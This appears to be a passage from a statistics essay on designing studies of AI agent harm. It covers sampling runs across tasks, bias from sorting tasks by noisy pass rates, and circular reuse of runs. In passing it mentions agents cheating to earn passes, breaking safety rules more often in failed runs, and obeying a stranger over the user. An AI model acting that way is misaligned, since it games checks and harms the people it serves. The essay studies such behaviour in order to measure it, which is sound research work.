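variance of the average = (between-task variance + within-task variance) / number of tasks.

The within-task variance here is p(1 − p)/n averaged over the tasks, so it already accounts for the n runs of each task. In the simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the average was 0.073. Unless those 20 tasks were the only ones of interest, unlimited runs of them would have reduced it only to about 0.071.

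The table shows four ways to divide one model's 8,000 solve runs among tasks when the true values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12, and p(1 − p) averages 1/6. With 200 tasks and 40 runs each, for example, the standard error is √((1/12 + 1/240)/200), or 0.021. The last column uses the binomial model and bin edges at 0.2 and 0.8.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average | Tasks in the wrong bin |
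|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.6 points | 64% |
| 800 | 10 | 1.1 points | 18% |
| 200 | 40 | 2.1 points | 10% |
| 80 | 100 | 3.3 points | 6% |

For a fixed number of runs, running each task once gives the most precise average but sorts tasks into difficulty bins least accurately. The middle bin is empty because each task's estimated solve rate is either 0% or 100%. Adding tasks doesn't change the share placed in the wrong bin, so the harm rate for each bin becomes more precise, but the bins still contain misplaced tasks.

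New tasks also cost money to prepare, which shifts the balance even for an average score. If preparing a task costs as much as c runs, the variance formula is smallest for a given budget at

runs per task = √(c × average p(1 − p) / between-task variance).

With the even spread above and c = 50, this gives √(50 × 2) = 10 runs per task, which is still too few for binning.

Estimating the harm rate, by contrast, requires many tasks in each bin but only a few runs of each. Because of this conflict, it helps to divide solve runs unevenly, with few on the tasks that are easy to place in a bin.

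### A short first pass, then more runs near the edges

Suppose researchers run every task 10 times and then decide which tasks need another 30. If solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each count from 0 to 10 successes is equally likely. The chance that the first 10 runs put a task in the wrong bin is as follows.

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of the wrong bin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
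| 0 or 10 | 8.6% | stop |
| 1 or 9 | 32% | 30 more runs |
| 2 or 8 | 38% | 30 more runs |
| 3 or 7 | 16% | 30 more runs |
| 4 or 6 | 5.2% | stop |
| 5 | 2.3% | stop |

Six of the eleven possible counts from the first 10 runs lead to 30 more runs, so the average is 10 + 30 × 6/11, or about 26 runs per task instead of 40. For two models and 200 tasks, solve runs fall from 16,000 to about 10,500. At the average price of Fable 5.2 at high effort and Haiku 5.5, cutting these 5,500 runs saves about $26,600. The share of tasks in the wrong bin rises from 9.9% to 10.5%, or about one more task in 200 for each model.

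This plan saves 45% of the solve runs for the consistent agent in the earlier example, which has most tasks at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and 28% for the agent with most tasks at 0.15 or 0.3.

The saved runs are probably better used on new tasks than on the borderline ones. They would cover the solve and harm runs for about 75 more tasks, and the middle bin would then have enough tasks to distinguish a 10% harm rate from one of about 15.5%, instead of 17%. Giving the borderline tasks 65 runs each would only cut the misplaced share to about 9%.

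This plan has two main risks. The first is that a task with p = 0.25 fails ten times in a row 5.6% of the time and then stays in the lowest bin permanently. If an agent has many tasks just above 0.2, such mistakes add up. The second is that borderline tasks get most of their runs later than the others, so a provider's model update between the two stages would affect them most. Rerunning a random sample of the settled tasks during the second stage would reveal such a change.

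Both models should also follow the same rule, so that their tasks get different numbers of runs only because of the results, not because the researchers paid more attention to one model.

### Deciding after every run

A sequential test extends this idea by checking the evidence after each run. The classic version compares two hypotheses on either side of the 0.2 edge, for example that p is 0.1 or that it is 0.3. It tracks the ratio of how likely the results are if p is 0.3 to how likely they are if p is 0.1. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The test stops when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19, which keeps the chance of error near 5% or lower if p is 0.1 or 0.3.

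Three successes in a row are enough to place the task above the edge, and twelve failures in a row are enough to place it below. On average, the test takes roughly 25 runs when p = 0.1 and 20 when p = 0.3, about half of the 43 in the planning rule. It takes longer when p is close to 0.2, so it needs a maximum number of runs. Computing an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stopping the first time it excludes the edge raises the error rate above 5%, because each check is another chance to be misled.

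Early stopping may save less in a study that bins tasks by difficulty than published figures suggest. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough, and that samples more cautiously when performance is near zero. In an evaluation of language models with 200 items and 10 repetitions, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and reached the same overall conclusions. But removing 97% of the 2,000 trials leaves only 60, so at least 140 items are never tried. That may be enough to estimate an overall score, but not to sort the items by difficulty.

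If the total number of runs is fixed in advance, they have to be divided among the tasks. Statisticians study this as the thresholding bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. Each machine, or "arm", has an unknown average payout, and the player has a fixed number of pulls to find out which averages exceed a threshold. Here the arms are tasks, the pulls are runs, and the threshold is a bin edge. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares the problem to an exam, which everyone above the mark passes, rather than a contest for the top places.

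The 2016 algorithm scores each task by

√(runs so far) × (distance of the pass rate from the threshold + tolerance)

and gives the next run to the task with the lowest score. With a threshold of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05, a task with 0 successes in 10 runs scores √10 × 0.25 = 0.79, and one with 3 in 10 scores √10 × 0.15 = 0.47. The second task therefore gets the next run. If its pass rate stays near 0.3, it keeps getting them until it has had 28, when its score passes 0.79.

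*LinearAPT* (2024) defines failure as putting any arm on the wrong side of the threshold, unless that arm is within the tolerance. With a threshold of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05, a task with p = 0.18 may go into either bin. This suits a stratified study because such a task is hardly different from one with p = 0.22.

But counting the whole result as a failure because of one misplaced task is too strict. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimize the expected number of misclassified arms (here, tasks), which is closer to what a binning study needs. An algorithm with this goal can stop testing a few tasks whose solve rates are very close to the threshold and use the runs where they correct more errors.

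Neither method fits agent studies perfectly. Both choose one run at a time, but agent runs can take an hour and researchers want to do hundreds at once. They would therefore have to choose runs in batches. When there are two bin edges, researchers could use the distance to the nearer one. The theory also assumes that p doesn't change during the study. For most studies, I expect the two-stage plan to get much of the benefit with far less trouble.

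Some adaptive methods have a different goal and don't carry over directly:

- *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) treats repeated trials of tool-using agents as a budget for finding serious failures and counts discoveries per dollar. This makes sense for an audit. But if researchers aim their harm runs at tasks that have already shown harm and then count every run equally, the harm rate comes out too high.
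- *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) is about training language models. After a few runs of a task, the method commits to it, abandons it or continues. Training can replace an abandoned task with another, but a study that drops tasks after a few unlucky runs changes the set it is trying to describe.

Adaptive sampling doesn't always help, either. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested it on language models rather than agents. Choosing each prompt adaptively usually gave the same accuracy with fewer generations than going through the prompts in turn, but on one dataset it had no significant advantage.

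### Stopping early biases the pass rate

Stopping when the result looks clear can bias the measured pass rate. In an extreme case, a study runs each task up to 10 times but stops at the first success. If a task has p = 0.2, the agent has a 20% chance of solving it on the first run, which gives a pass rate of 1, and a 16% chance of first solving it on the second, which gives a pass rate of 0.5. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the pass rate is 0.39, almost twice the true value.

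The two-stage plan has a milder form of this bias. When p = 0.1, the agent fails all of the first 10 runs 35% of the time. The plan then stops, leaving the estimated pass rate at 0. If the agent is lucky and succeeds twice, the task gets 30 more runs, which usually lower the estimate. Because the extra runs correct lucky starts but not these unlucky ones, the average estimate is 0.077 instead of 0.1. When p = 0.3, the bias is upward because the plan often stops after 4 or 5 successes, and the average estimate is 0.33.

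The bias pushes pass rates away from the edge, so the bins look more separated than they are. It can also differ between models, because it depends on where their tasks lie relative to the edge. The bin labels remain usable, since the calculation above already counts the errors that early stopping causes. But researchers shouldn't report the pooled pass rates as estimates of p. The first 10 runs of every task give an unbiased but noisier estimate, because they are made regardless of the results. A fresh set of runs made after the sorting also gives an unbiased estimate.

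### Guessing difficulty before paying for it

Results from similar tasks can replace some of the runs. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, while training language models on problems with checkable answers. They link problems whose content and reasoning look alike, sort them into groups, and assume that all problems in a group share one success probability. For each group, they start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then add the real results. If each of six problems in a group has had only two runs, and 3 of those 12 runs succeeded, the estimate for every problem in the group is (3 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 0.29. The full method also lets a problem belong partly to several groups and revises its membership as results arrive.

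Liu and colleagues report better training results for the same number of runs. This is weaker evidence for using group estimates in binning, because a single odd task matters more there. If one of the six problems contains a trap and has p = 0.05, the group estimate puts it in the middle bin. Agent tasks that look alike can easily differ this way, for example if one of two similar repositories has a broken test.

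A cheap model can also be run first to help predict which tasks an expensive one will solve. Ten runs of each of the 200 tasks would cost about $360 with GPT-6 Luna and about $15,000 with Fable 5.2 at high effort. The cheap model's successes are probably more informative than its failures, because the strongest agents in *Embodied First Exam* solved nearly everything the weaker ones could. A task that the cheap model fails may be easy or hard for the expensive one.

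Predictions are safest when used to decide how many runs a task gets rather than which bin it goes into, because a wrong prediction then mostly wastes some runs. If the scout solves a task every time, the expensive model might attempt it 5 times first, and get the full number of runs only if it fails one of those attempts.

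## Why tasks with equal observed pass rates are not equally hard for strong and weak models

Suppose a strong and a weak model each solve a task in 3 of 5 runs, and a study puts both tasks in the middle bin before measuring harm in fresh runs. The strong model's task is probably easier for it than the weak model's task is for the weak model. Three successes in five can come from an easy task with some bad luck or a hard task with some good luck. Most of a strong model's tasks are easy for it, so its result more likely reflects bad luck, while a weak model's more likely reflects good luck.

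In the opening example, 80% of the tasks were easy for the strong model and 30% for the weak one, and both models did harm in 5% of easy runs and 20% of hard runs. Suppose p is 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones. The chance of 3 successes in 5 runs is then 20.5% for an easy task and 23.0% for a hard one, so getting 3 successes is almost no evidence of whether a task is easy or hard. Among tasks with 3 successes, 78% of the strong model's are easy, compared with 28% of the weak model's. In fresh runs of these tasks, the strong model does harm 8.3% of the time and the weak model 15.9%. Over all tasks, the rates were 8% and 15.5%, so matching tasks by pass rate removed none of the gap.

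Fresh harm runs don't help, because the mistake lies in which tasks the study compares. (Counting harm in the solve runs themselves adds a further bias.)

### Kelley's formula

Educational testing has the same problem, with students in place of tasks and test questions in place of runs. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that the usual theory defines a student's true score as the average score over endless repetitions of the measurement. The solve probability p is the same kind of quantity. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences:

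reliability = variance of true p / variance of observed pass rates.

To predict p from the observed pass rate, take the straight line that fits best. Its slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the observed rates. The noise averages zero at every value of p, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which equals the variance of p. The slope is therefore the reliability. The line also passes through the model's average on both axes, which gives

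expected true p = reliability × observed rate + (1 − reliability) × model's average.

Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, traces this formula to a 1947 statistics textbook by Truman Kelley. The best estimate for each task is its observed rate when reliability is 1 and the model's average when reliability is 0. When reliability is in between, the estimate falls between those two values, so two models with different averages have different expected values of p at the same observed rate.

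The formula describes the average of all tasks with a given pass rate, and it can be far off for a single task. Brennan also points out that a person has one of these estimates for each group they belong to, and the same is true of tasks. If a strong model solves two thirds of all tasks but only 40% of the database tasks, using the database average instead of the overall average gives a lower estimate for a database task with 3 successes in 5 runs.

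Lee and Harris stress that researchers have to choose what counts as a repetition, and that reliability depends on this choice. In their example, someone who wants to know how stable scores are across occasions, but tests everyone on only one occasion, overestimates the reliability. Doing all of an agent study's runs in one afternoon could cause the same error if the provider's service varies from day to day.

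### Three successes in five runs

The Beta distribution is a convenient description of how p varies across tasks. It has two parameters, which act like imaginary successes and failures added to the real results, as in the group estimates that Liu and colleagues used. Suppose the strong model's values of p follow Beta(4, 2), with an average of 4/6, or 0.667, and the weak model's follow Beta(2, 4), with an average of 0.333. After k successes in n runs, the expected p is

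(first parameter + k) / (sum of parameters + n).

With 3 successes in 5 runs, the estimate is (4 + 3)/(6 + 5) = 0.636 for the strong model and (2 + 3)/(6 + 5) = 0.455 for the weak one. Kelley's formula gives the same answers. For a Beta distribution, the reliability is n/(n + sum of parameters), here 5/11 or 0.455, and the strong model's estimate is 0.455 × 0.6 + 0.545 × 0.667 = 0.636. For other distributions, Kelley's formula is only an approximation. In the example with two kinds of task, it gives 0.67 for the strong model instead of the exact 0.71.

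Now suppose both models have the same harm curve, meaning the same relation between p and the harm rate:

harm rate = 0.30 − 0.25p.

On tasks with 3 successes in 5 runs, the strong model does harm in 14.1% of fresh runs and the weak one in 18.6%. The strong model therefore looks 4.5 percentage points safer, although the two behave identically at every level of difficulty. The weak model would have to solve a task 5 times out of 5 for its expected p to reach 0.636.

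The table shows what happens when both models pass 60% of the runs and the number of runs grows.

| Result | Reliability | Expected p, strong | Expected p, weak | Harm, strong | Harm, weak | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.636 | 0.455 | 14.1% | 18.6% | 4.5 points |
| 6 of 10 | 0.63 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 14.4% | 17.5% | 3.1 points |
| 12 of 20 | 0.77 | 0.615 | 0.538 | 14.6% | 16.5% | 1.9 points |
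| 30 of 50 | 0.89 | 0.607 | 0.571 | 14.8% | 15.7% | 0.9 points |
| 60 of 100 | 0.94 | 0.604 | 0.585 | 14.9% | 15.4% | 0.5 points |

Over all their tasks, the two models do harm in 13.3% and 21.7% of runs. This 8.3-point gap comes entirely from task difficulty, yet matching tasks on their pass rates over five runs still leaves 4.5 points, or 55% of it. In general, matching removes a share of the false gap equal to the reliability of the pass rates, so a study with a reliability of 0.45 removes only 45% of the false gap while appearing to remove all of it.

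More harm runs make the false gap more likely to appear statistically significant, because they measure it more precisely. With 2,000 harm runs per model, ten per task, on tasks with 3 successes in 5 attempts, a study would have about a 60% chance of finding the gap significant, assuming Khurdi's correlation between runs.

### How many solve runs keep the mismatch small

When the Beta parameters of both models have the same sum, the mismatch in expected p is

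mismatch = (difference in averages) × sum / (sum + n).

Solving for n gives the number of runs that brings the mismatch down to a chosen limit:

n = sum × (difference in averages / limit − 1).

In the example, the averages differ by 1/3 and the parameters sum to 6. Limiting the mismatch to 0.05 requires 6 × (0.333/0.05 − 1), or about 34 runs per task. On this harm curve, that mismatch still produces a false gap of 1.25 points.

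Far fewer runs are enough when a model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves the rest, because the true values of p are then so spread out that the noise is small by comparison. For example, Beta(0.8, 0.4) and Beta(0.4, 0.8) have the same averages as before, but their parameters sum to 1.2. With these distributions, about 7 runs per task keep the mismatch below 0.05, and five runs per task already give a reliability of 0.81.

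Real agents seem to be closer to the second case. For a Beta distribution, the single-run correlation that Mustahsan and colleagues measured equals 1/(1 + sum), where "sum" is the sum of the distribution's two parameters. Their 64-run figures for GPT-4o imply a sum of about 0.8 on the easiest GAIA questions and 2.3 on the hardest. For two models whose averages differ by a third, these sums would require about 5 and 13 runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Qwen3.8-27B always solved about 11% of its tasks and never solved another 11%, which fits a symmetric distribution with a sum of about 1.1. These are rough fits to a few published numbers. If a study fills the middle bin by removing tasks that its models always or never solve, the remaining values of p are more alike, so it needs more runs.

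The difference in averages matters just as much. With a difference of 0.1 instead of 0.333, a sum of 6 requires only 6 runs. But equal averages don't guarantee a fair comparison. If two models both average 0.5, one may still be more consistent, with parameters summing to 1.2 while the other's sum to 6. On tasks with 4 successes in 5 runs, the expected p is 0.74 for the more consistent model and 0.64 for the other, which makes the more consistent model look 2.6 points safer. On tasks with 1 success in 5, it looks 2.6 points more dangerous. These errors cancel over a bin symmetric around 0.5, but not in the easy and hard bins.

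Researchers can see the mismatch directly with a second set of solve runs. If they take the tasks that each model solved in 3 of 5 runs and run each task five more times, the strong model in the example will average 3.2 successes per task and the weak one 2.3. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard for their respective models, these averages would match.

### When the bias changes sign or disappears

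The false gap is the mismatch in p multiplied by the slope of the harm curve, so its sign reverses if harm rises with p. With a harm rate of 0.05 + 0.25p, on tasks with 3 successes in 5, the strong model does harm in 20.9% of runs and the weak one in 16.4%, which makes the strong model look 4.5 percentage points more dangerous. Harm could rise with p when damage takes skill, as with the phone agents that lost their screenshots. A study should therefore check whether harm rises or falls with p before assuming that this bias makes the strong model look safer.

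Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) worked out the same dependence for medical studies in *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable*. They consider a trait, such as frailty, that affects both who gets a treatment and how patients fare, when the records contain only an error-prone version of it. The direction of the bias depends on whether the trait raises or lowers the outcome and on whether treated patients have more or less of it. The bias is greatest when the recorded value carries no information about the true one, as is nearly the case for 3 successes in 5 in the two-kinds example.

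They also list four conditions under which the bias is zero. For a comparison of agents, these would be:

- the study sorts every task correctly;
- the harm rate doesn't depend on difficulty;
- both models have the same mix of easy and hard tasks;
- all tasks are equally hard.

Comparisons of agents with very different abilities are unlikely to meet any of them. Two models of similar ability come close to the third.

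### How noise flattens the harm curve of a single model

Misclassification also distorts the results for a single model. Some tasks in the hard and easy bins are really of medium difficulty, which brings the two bins' harm rates closer together and makes difficulty seem to matter less than it does.

If the harm curve is a straight line and the pass rates are exact, the measured slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability. In the Beta example, a true slope of −0.25 gives a measured slope of −0.114 with five runs and −0.223 with 50 runs.

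The next table shows the effect on bins with edges at 0.2 and 0.8. "Perfect" means that the study sorts tasks by their exact p. "5 runs" means that it sorts them by their pass rate in five solve runs and measures harm in new runs.

| Bin | Strong, perfect | Strong, 5 runs | Weak, perfect | Weak, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 26.0% | 20.9% | 26.9% | 25.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 15.1% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 20.8% |
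| Above 0.8 | 8.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 14.1% |

For each model, the difference between the hard and easy bins shrinks from 17.9 points to 11.4. The strong model's hard bin changes most. Few tasks are truly that hard for the strong model, so 88% of the tasks it fails in all five runs have a p above 0.2. Using this bin to predict the model's harm rate on very hard tasks would give 20.9% instead of the correct 26.0%.

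The differences between the two models grow instead. In the hard and easy bins, noise raises the gap from 0.8 points under perfect sorting to 4.5. Because the middle bin is wide, its gap is 4.8 points even under perfect sorting, and noise raises it to 6.6. More solve runs would remove only the part that noise adds.

When noise makes the observed pass rate a poor measure of difficulty, the analysis understates the effect of difficulty on harm. Adjusting for the pass rate then removes only part of that effect, and the rest shows up as a false difference between the models.

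Replacing the bins with a regression that includes the pass rate doesn't solve this. Arpino, Bacci and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling*, give the bias for a study that compares two groups while adjusting for a noisy test score:

bias = b × (1 − ρ) × c / (v − ρ × c²).

In the agent version, b is the change in harm per standard deviation of p, and ρ is the reliability over both models' tasks together. The model label is 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one. Its variance is v, and c is its covariance with p when p is measured in standard deviations. For the Beta example with equal numbers of tasks, b is −6.1 points, ρ is 0.61, c is 0.342 and v is 0.25. The bias is then −4.5 points, the same false advantage for the strong model as before.

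### Matched children and a program that seemed to do harm

The best-known case of this error concerns Head Start, an American preschool program for children from poor families. Evaluators compared children in the program with untreated children from the same communities, who were often more able on average. In 1970, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher argued that matching such groups on test scores makes the program look harmful. They give the same warning about the usual statistical adjustments in a passage quoted in Barnow's *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect* (1972).

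The reasoning is the same as for the two models. When a child from the less able group and one from the more able group get the same score on a first test, the child from the less able group probably had better luck. That luck is unlikely to repeat on the second test, so this child tends to score lower than the other, even if the program did nothing.

Barnow wrote out the model behind the argument and simulated it with 2,000 children. True ability averaged 4 in the program group and 6 in the control group, with a variance of 1 in each. Both tests added noise with a variance of 1, so their reliability was 0.5. The program had no effect. By Kelley's formula, children from the two groups with equal first scores should differ on the second test by (1 − 0.5) × (6 − 4) = 1 point. The regression estimated that the program lowered scores by 0.9955 points.

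This shows that a useless program can look harmful and a helpful one can look useless, but it doesn't show that Head Start worked. Almost the same arithmetic applies to agents, with the weak model in place of the program group. The simulated groups differed in ability by two standard deviations, and the models in the Beta example differ by 1.9.

In Barnow's model, evaluators could avoid the bias by comparing how much each child's score changed between the tests, because both tests measured the same ability. That method doesn't work here because solve runs and harm runs measure different things, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless.

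Researchers were still making this error decades after it was discovered. In *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, Eriksson and Häggström (2014) reanalyzed a 2008 study of 105 first graders, which concluded that children who placed numbers more evenly along a line learned more from arithmetic training. These children had also started with better arithmetic scores, and the study compared children with equal starting scores. Eriksson and Häggström found that the resulting bias could explain the whole effect. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which no child's ability changed, and more than 98% showed a positive effect on learning.

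They also explain that such disputes are hard to settle because the same data could come from noisy tests of unchanged ability or from perfect tests of ability that really changed. Researchers therefore need outside knowledge about the noise. Researchers studying agents have an advantage because they can rerun a task from an identical starting state, with no learning or growing up in between, and the binomial model predicts how much the results should vary.

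### Checking test questions for bias

Testing organizations check whether a question is unfair to a group of test takers. For example, a mathematics problem written in complicated English may be unfair to people who learned English as a second language. A widely used check compares people from two groups who got the same total score on the test, including the question being checked. If one group does worse on that question, the question may be biased against them.

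Shealy and Stout (1991) show in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items* that matching people by observed score can make a fair question look biased. If one group is more able on average, its members are also more able on average than members of the other group with the same score. They therefore do better on any question that measures ability, even a fair one. In a comparison of agents, the two models correspond to the groups, and harm corresponds to the question being tested for bias.

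*A model-based standardization approach that separates true bias/DIF from group ability differences* (1993) presents a correction that became known as SIBTEST. The correction first estimates the true score behind each observed score by applying Kelley's formula within each group, using that group's own average and reliability. It then uses the local slope of the results to estimate how each group would do on the question at a common true score halfway between the two groups' estimates.

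Shealy and Stout tested the correction in 84 simulated situations, with 100 trials of each. In 36 of them, no question was biased, so a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. In the 12 unbiased situations where the groups were one standard deviation apart, false alarms averaged about 8%. The correction seems to remove most of the problem, but perhaps not all.

These simulations used 1,000 to 3,000 people per group and tests of 25 or 40 questions. A study of agents might have 200 tasks per model and ten solve runs of each, so its estimates of the averages and reliabilities would be much rougher. Shealy and Stout regard a gap of one standard deviation as large, but a strong and a weak model can easily be further apart. Shealy and Stout also assume that some questions measure only the intended ability. For agents, the equivalent is a set of solve runs in which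 passes obtained by cheating don't count as successes. The agent problem is easier in one respect, because runs of one task repeat the same trial, while the questions on a test differ in difficulty.

*Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and Logistic Regression DIF Procedures* (2009) reports that two common methods, when uncorrected, produce too many false positives if the groups differ greatly, the test is short and the samples are large. An agent study with few solve runs and many harm runs would have the same weakness.

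### Why clinical trials can tolerate wrong strata

Clinical trials also sort patients into strata, for example by disease severity, and investigators sometimes record the wrong stratum. *A note on stratification errors in the analysis of clinical trials* (Thomas, 2023) reports a usual error rate of 1–2%, with up to 10% in one large trial. Such errors rarely undermine the result. In the paper's simulations, the estimated treatment effect stayed unbiased even when 15% of patients in one stratum and 30% in the other were initially placed in the wrong one, as long as the analysis used the corrected strata. The main effect of the errors was some loss of precision.

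Putting tasks in the wrong bin does more harm in an agent study than putting patients in the wrong stratum does in a clinical trial. A trial assigns treatments at random, so patients in the wrong stratum are about equally common in both treatment groups. Nothing balances the errors of two models in this way, because a task that a strong model sometimes fails and a task that a weak model sometimes solves tend to end up in the wrong bin for opposite reasons. Researchers can also look up a patient's correct stratum later, but they never learn the true p of a task. Errors are also more common in agent studies. In the earlier calculation with evenly spread true values, ten runs per task put 18% of tasks in the wrong bin.

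Noise can also be harmless without random assignment if the noisy score itself determines who gets the treatment. Nab and colleagues give the example of a doctor who decides whether to start HIV treatment from a measured count of immune cells. Among patients with the same measured count, the treatment decision is then unrelated to the true count, so adjusting for the measured count is enough. Barnow found the same for a program that admits children by their first test score. In a simulation with 2,000 children, the estimated effect of a program with no real effect was 0.02 points, whereas matching separate groups had produced an apparent loss of one point.

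The exception would apply if a company sent each task to one of two agents solely according to a third agent's pass rate on it. Among tasks with the same pass rate, those sent to one agent would then not be systematically harder for the third agent than those sent to the other. But the two groups could still differ in how hard they are for the agents that do the work. The exception doesn't apply when a study sorts tasks by each model's own pass rate, because the best estimate of p after a pass rate of 3 in 5 is 0.455 for one model and 0.636 for the other.

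## What goes wrong when the same runs set the bin and measure the harm

A study can save money by using each run both to estimate how hard the task is and to check for harm. This creates another bias, even with a single model. If an agent does harm mostly when it fails, an unlucky failure makes the task look harder and also makes harm more likely. The harm rate then seems to rise with difficulty even if every task is equally hard.

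### A harm gradient from identical tasks

In this example, an agent attempts 320 tasks five times each, and its chance of solving the task on any run is p = 0.5. It does harm in 20% of its failed runs and never in successful ones, so its true harm rate is 0.5 × 20% = 10% on every task. The table groups the tasks by how many of the five runs succeeded and gives the expected results for each group.

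| Successes in 5 runs | Tasks | Harm in the same runs | Harm in fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 50 | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 12% | 10% |
| 3 | 100 | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 50 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 10% |

The agent failed all five runs on the tasks with no successes, and it does harm in a fifth of failed runs. The tasks with five successes had no failed runs, so no harm could occur. Fresh runs give 10% in every row because the tasks never differed. *Regressive research* makes a similar point about psychology experiments, using an imaginary awareness test that works like a coin toss. The people the test labels "unaware" are no different from the rest, so their results on another measure are average.

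More runs don't flatten the false gradient. If the harm rates in failed and successful runs are the same for every task, then for any number of runs,

harm in the same runs = (1 − pass rate) × harm rate in failed runs + pass rate × harm rate in successful runs.

In the example, a pass rate of 0.4 always goes with a harm rate of 12%. More runs make extreme pass rates rarer but don't change this link. With 50 runs per task, about 97% of the tasks have pass rates from 0.36 to 0.64, and harm rates fall from 12.8% to 7.2% across that range.

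The bias can also create a false difference between agents. Suppose another agent has p = 0.5 on the same tasks but does harm in 10% of its runs, whether they succeed or fail. The two agents have the same harm rate on every task. But the agent that does harm only when it fails appears to have twice the other's harm rate on tasks with no successes, and a harm rate of zero on tasks with five successes.

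When harm mostly accompanies success, as with cheating that earns a pass, the false gradient reverses and harm looks more common on easier tasks. Counting only clean solves as successes makes cheating look more common on harder tasks instead, because every run with a cheat then counts as a failure. A task with five clean solves in five runs will show no cheating in those runs, even if the agent is prone to cheating.

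Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis or "double dipping". Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of sorting neurons by their activity before a treatment. Afterward, the quiet neurons seem to have become more active and the active ones quieter, a pattern that can appear in pure noise. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They also showed that a common method, which seemed to tell from brain activity which of two tasks a person was doing with more than 90% accuracy, did equally well on random numbers, where its true accuracy was 50%. This happened because the method had used all the data, including the test data, to choose which parts of the brain to analyze.

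They explain that reusing data is safe if the result would be statistically independent of the selection when there is no real effect. For agents, this means the same runs can set a task's bin and measure harm if harm is equally likely in the task's failed and successful runs. Most kinds of harm probably don't meet this condition.

A related pattern appears when language models answer questions rather than act as agents. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and sorted the questions by Llama 3's accuracy. Among the 454 questions with an accuracy of at most 20%, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Among the 187 with an accuracy of at least 80%, it did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Cacioli used the same Llama 3 answers to bin the questions and to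 calculate the change in accuracy, so luck could contribute to this pattern. But the estimated reliability was about 0.97, so luck probably explains only a small part of it. Much of the pattern arises because accuracy can't fall much from near 0% or rise much from near 100%, and using fresh answers wouldn't change that.

### How often do failed runs do harm?

The 20% in the example is a fact about the agent that could help a company decide which runs to inspect. Treating it as a fact about hard tasks is a mistake, because failed runs in the example are more harmful than successful ones but no task is more harmful than another.

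Real agents seem to break safety rules more often in failed runs. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, for a total of 53,100 runs, and graded correctness and safety separately. Of the 26,151 fully correct runs, 9.9% failed a safety criterion, compared with 21.3% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the grading, because an answer can fail some safety criteria by omitting something. For example, a plan that doesn't mention a child's school pickup fails the criterion about keeping the pickup covered. If these two rates applied to a set of equally hard tasks, using the same runs to bin the tasks and measure harm would produce a false trend in the harm rate, from 21.3% for tasks with no successes to 9.9% for tasks where every run succeeded.

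The gap is wider for models that control robots. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), 58% of failed episodes broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. In *SafeManip* (2026), the risk of a violation per safety-relevant event was about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed episodes as in successful ones, which suggests that the gap isn't only due to failed episodes having more occasions for harm.

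Pooled figures like these still mix the effect of failing with the effect of difficulty, since more of the failures come from hard tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison of how long coding agents' runs are. Over all tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps to the failed runs' 39.6. To find out whether failure itself goes with harm, researchers should compare failed and successful runs of the same task by the same agent. Even then, the harm may have caused the failure, as when an agent obeys a stranger instead of the user.

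### Skills that seemed to hurt

The best-documented agent case of this bias concerns skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that a coding agent can load as needed. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills. Success rose on average, but skills seemed to make some agents worse at some tasks. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalyzed 7,554 of the public runs to see whether those losses were real. The runs cover 1,421 pairs of an agent configuration and a task, and each pair was run at most three times with skills and three times without. The outcome was task success, so the reanalysis shows that the bias occurs in agent data but not how large it would be for harm.

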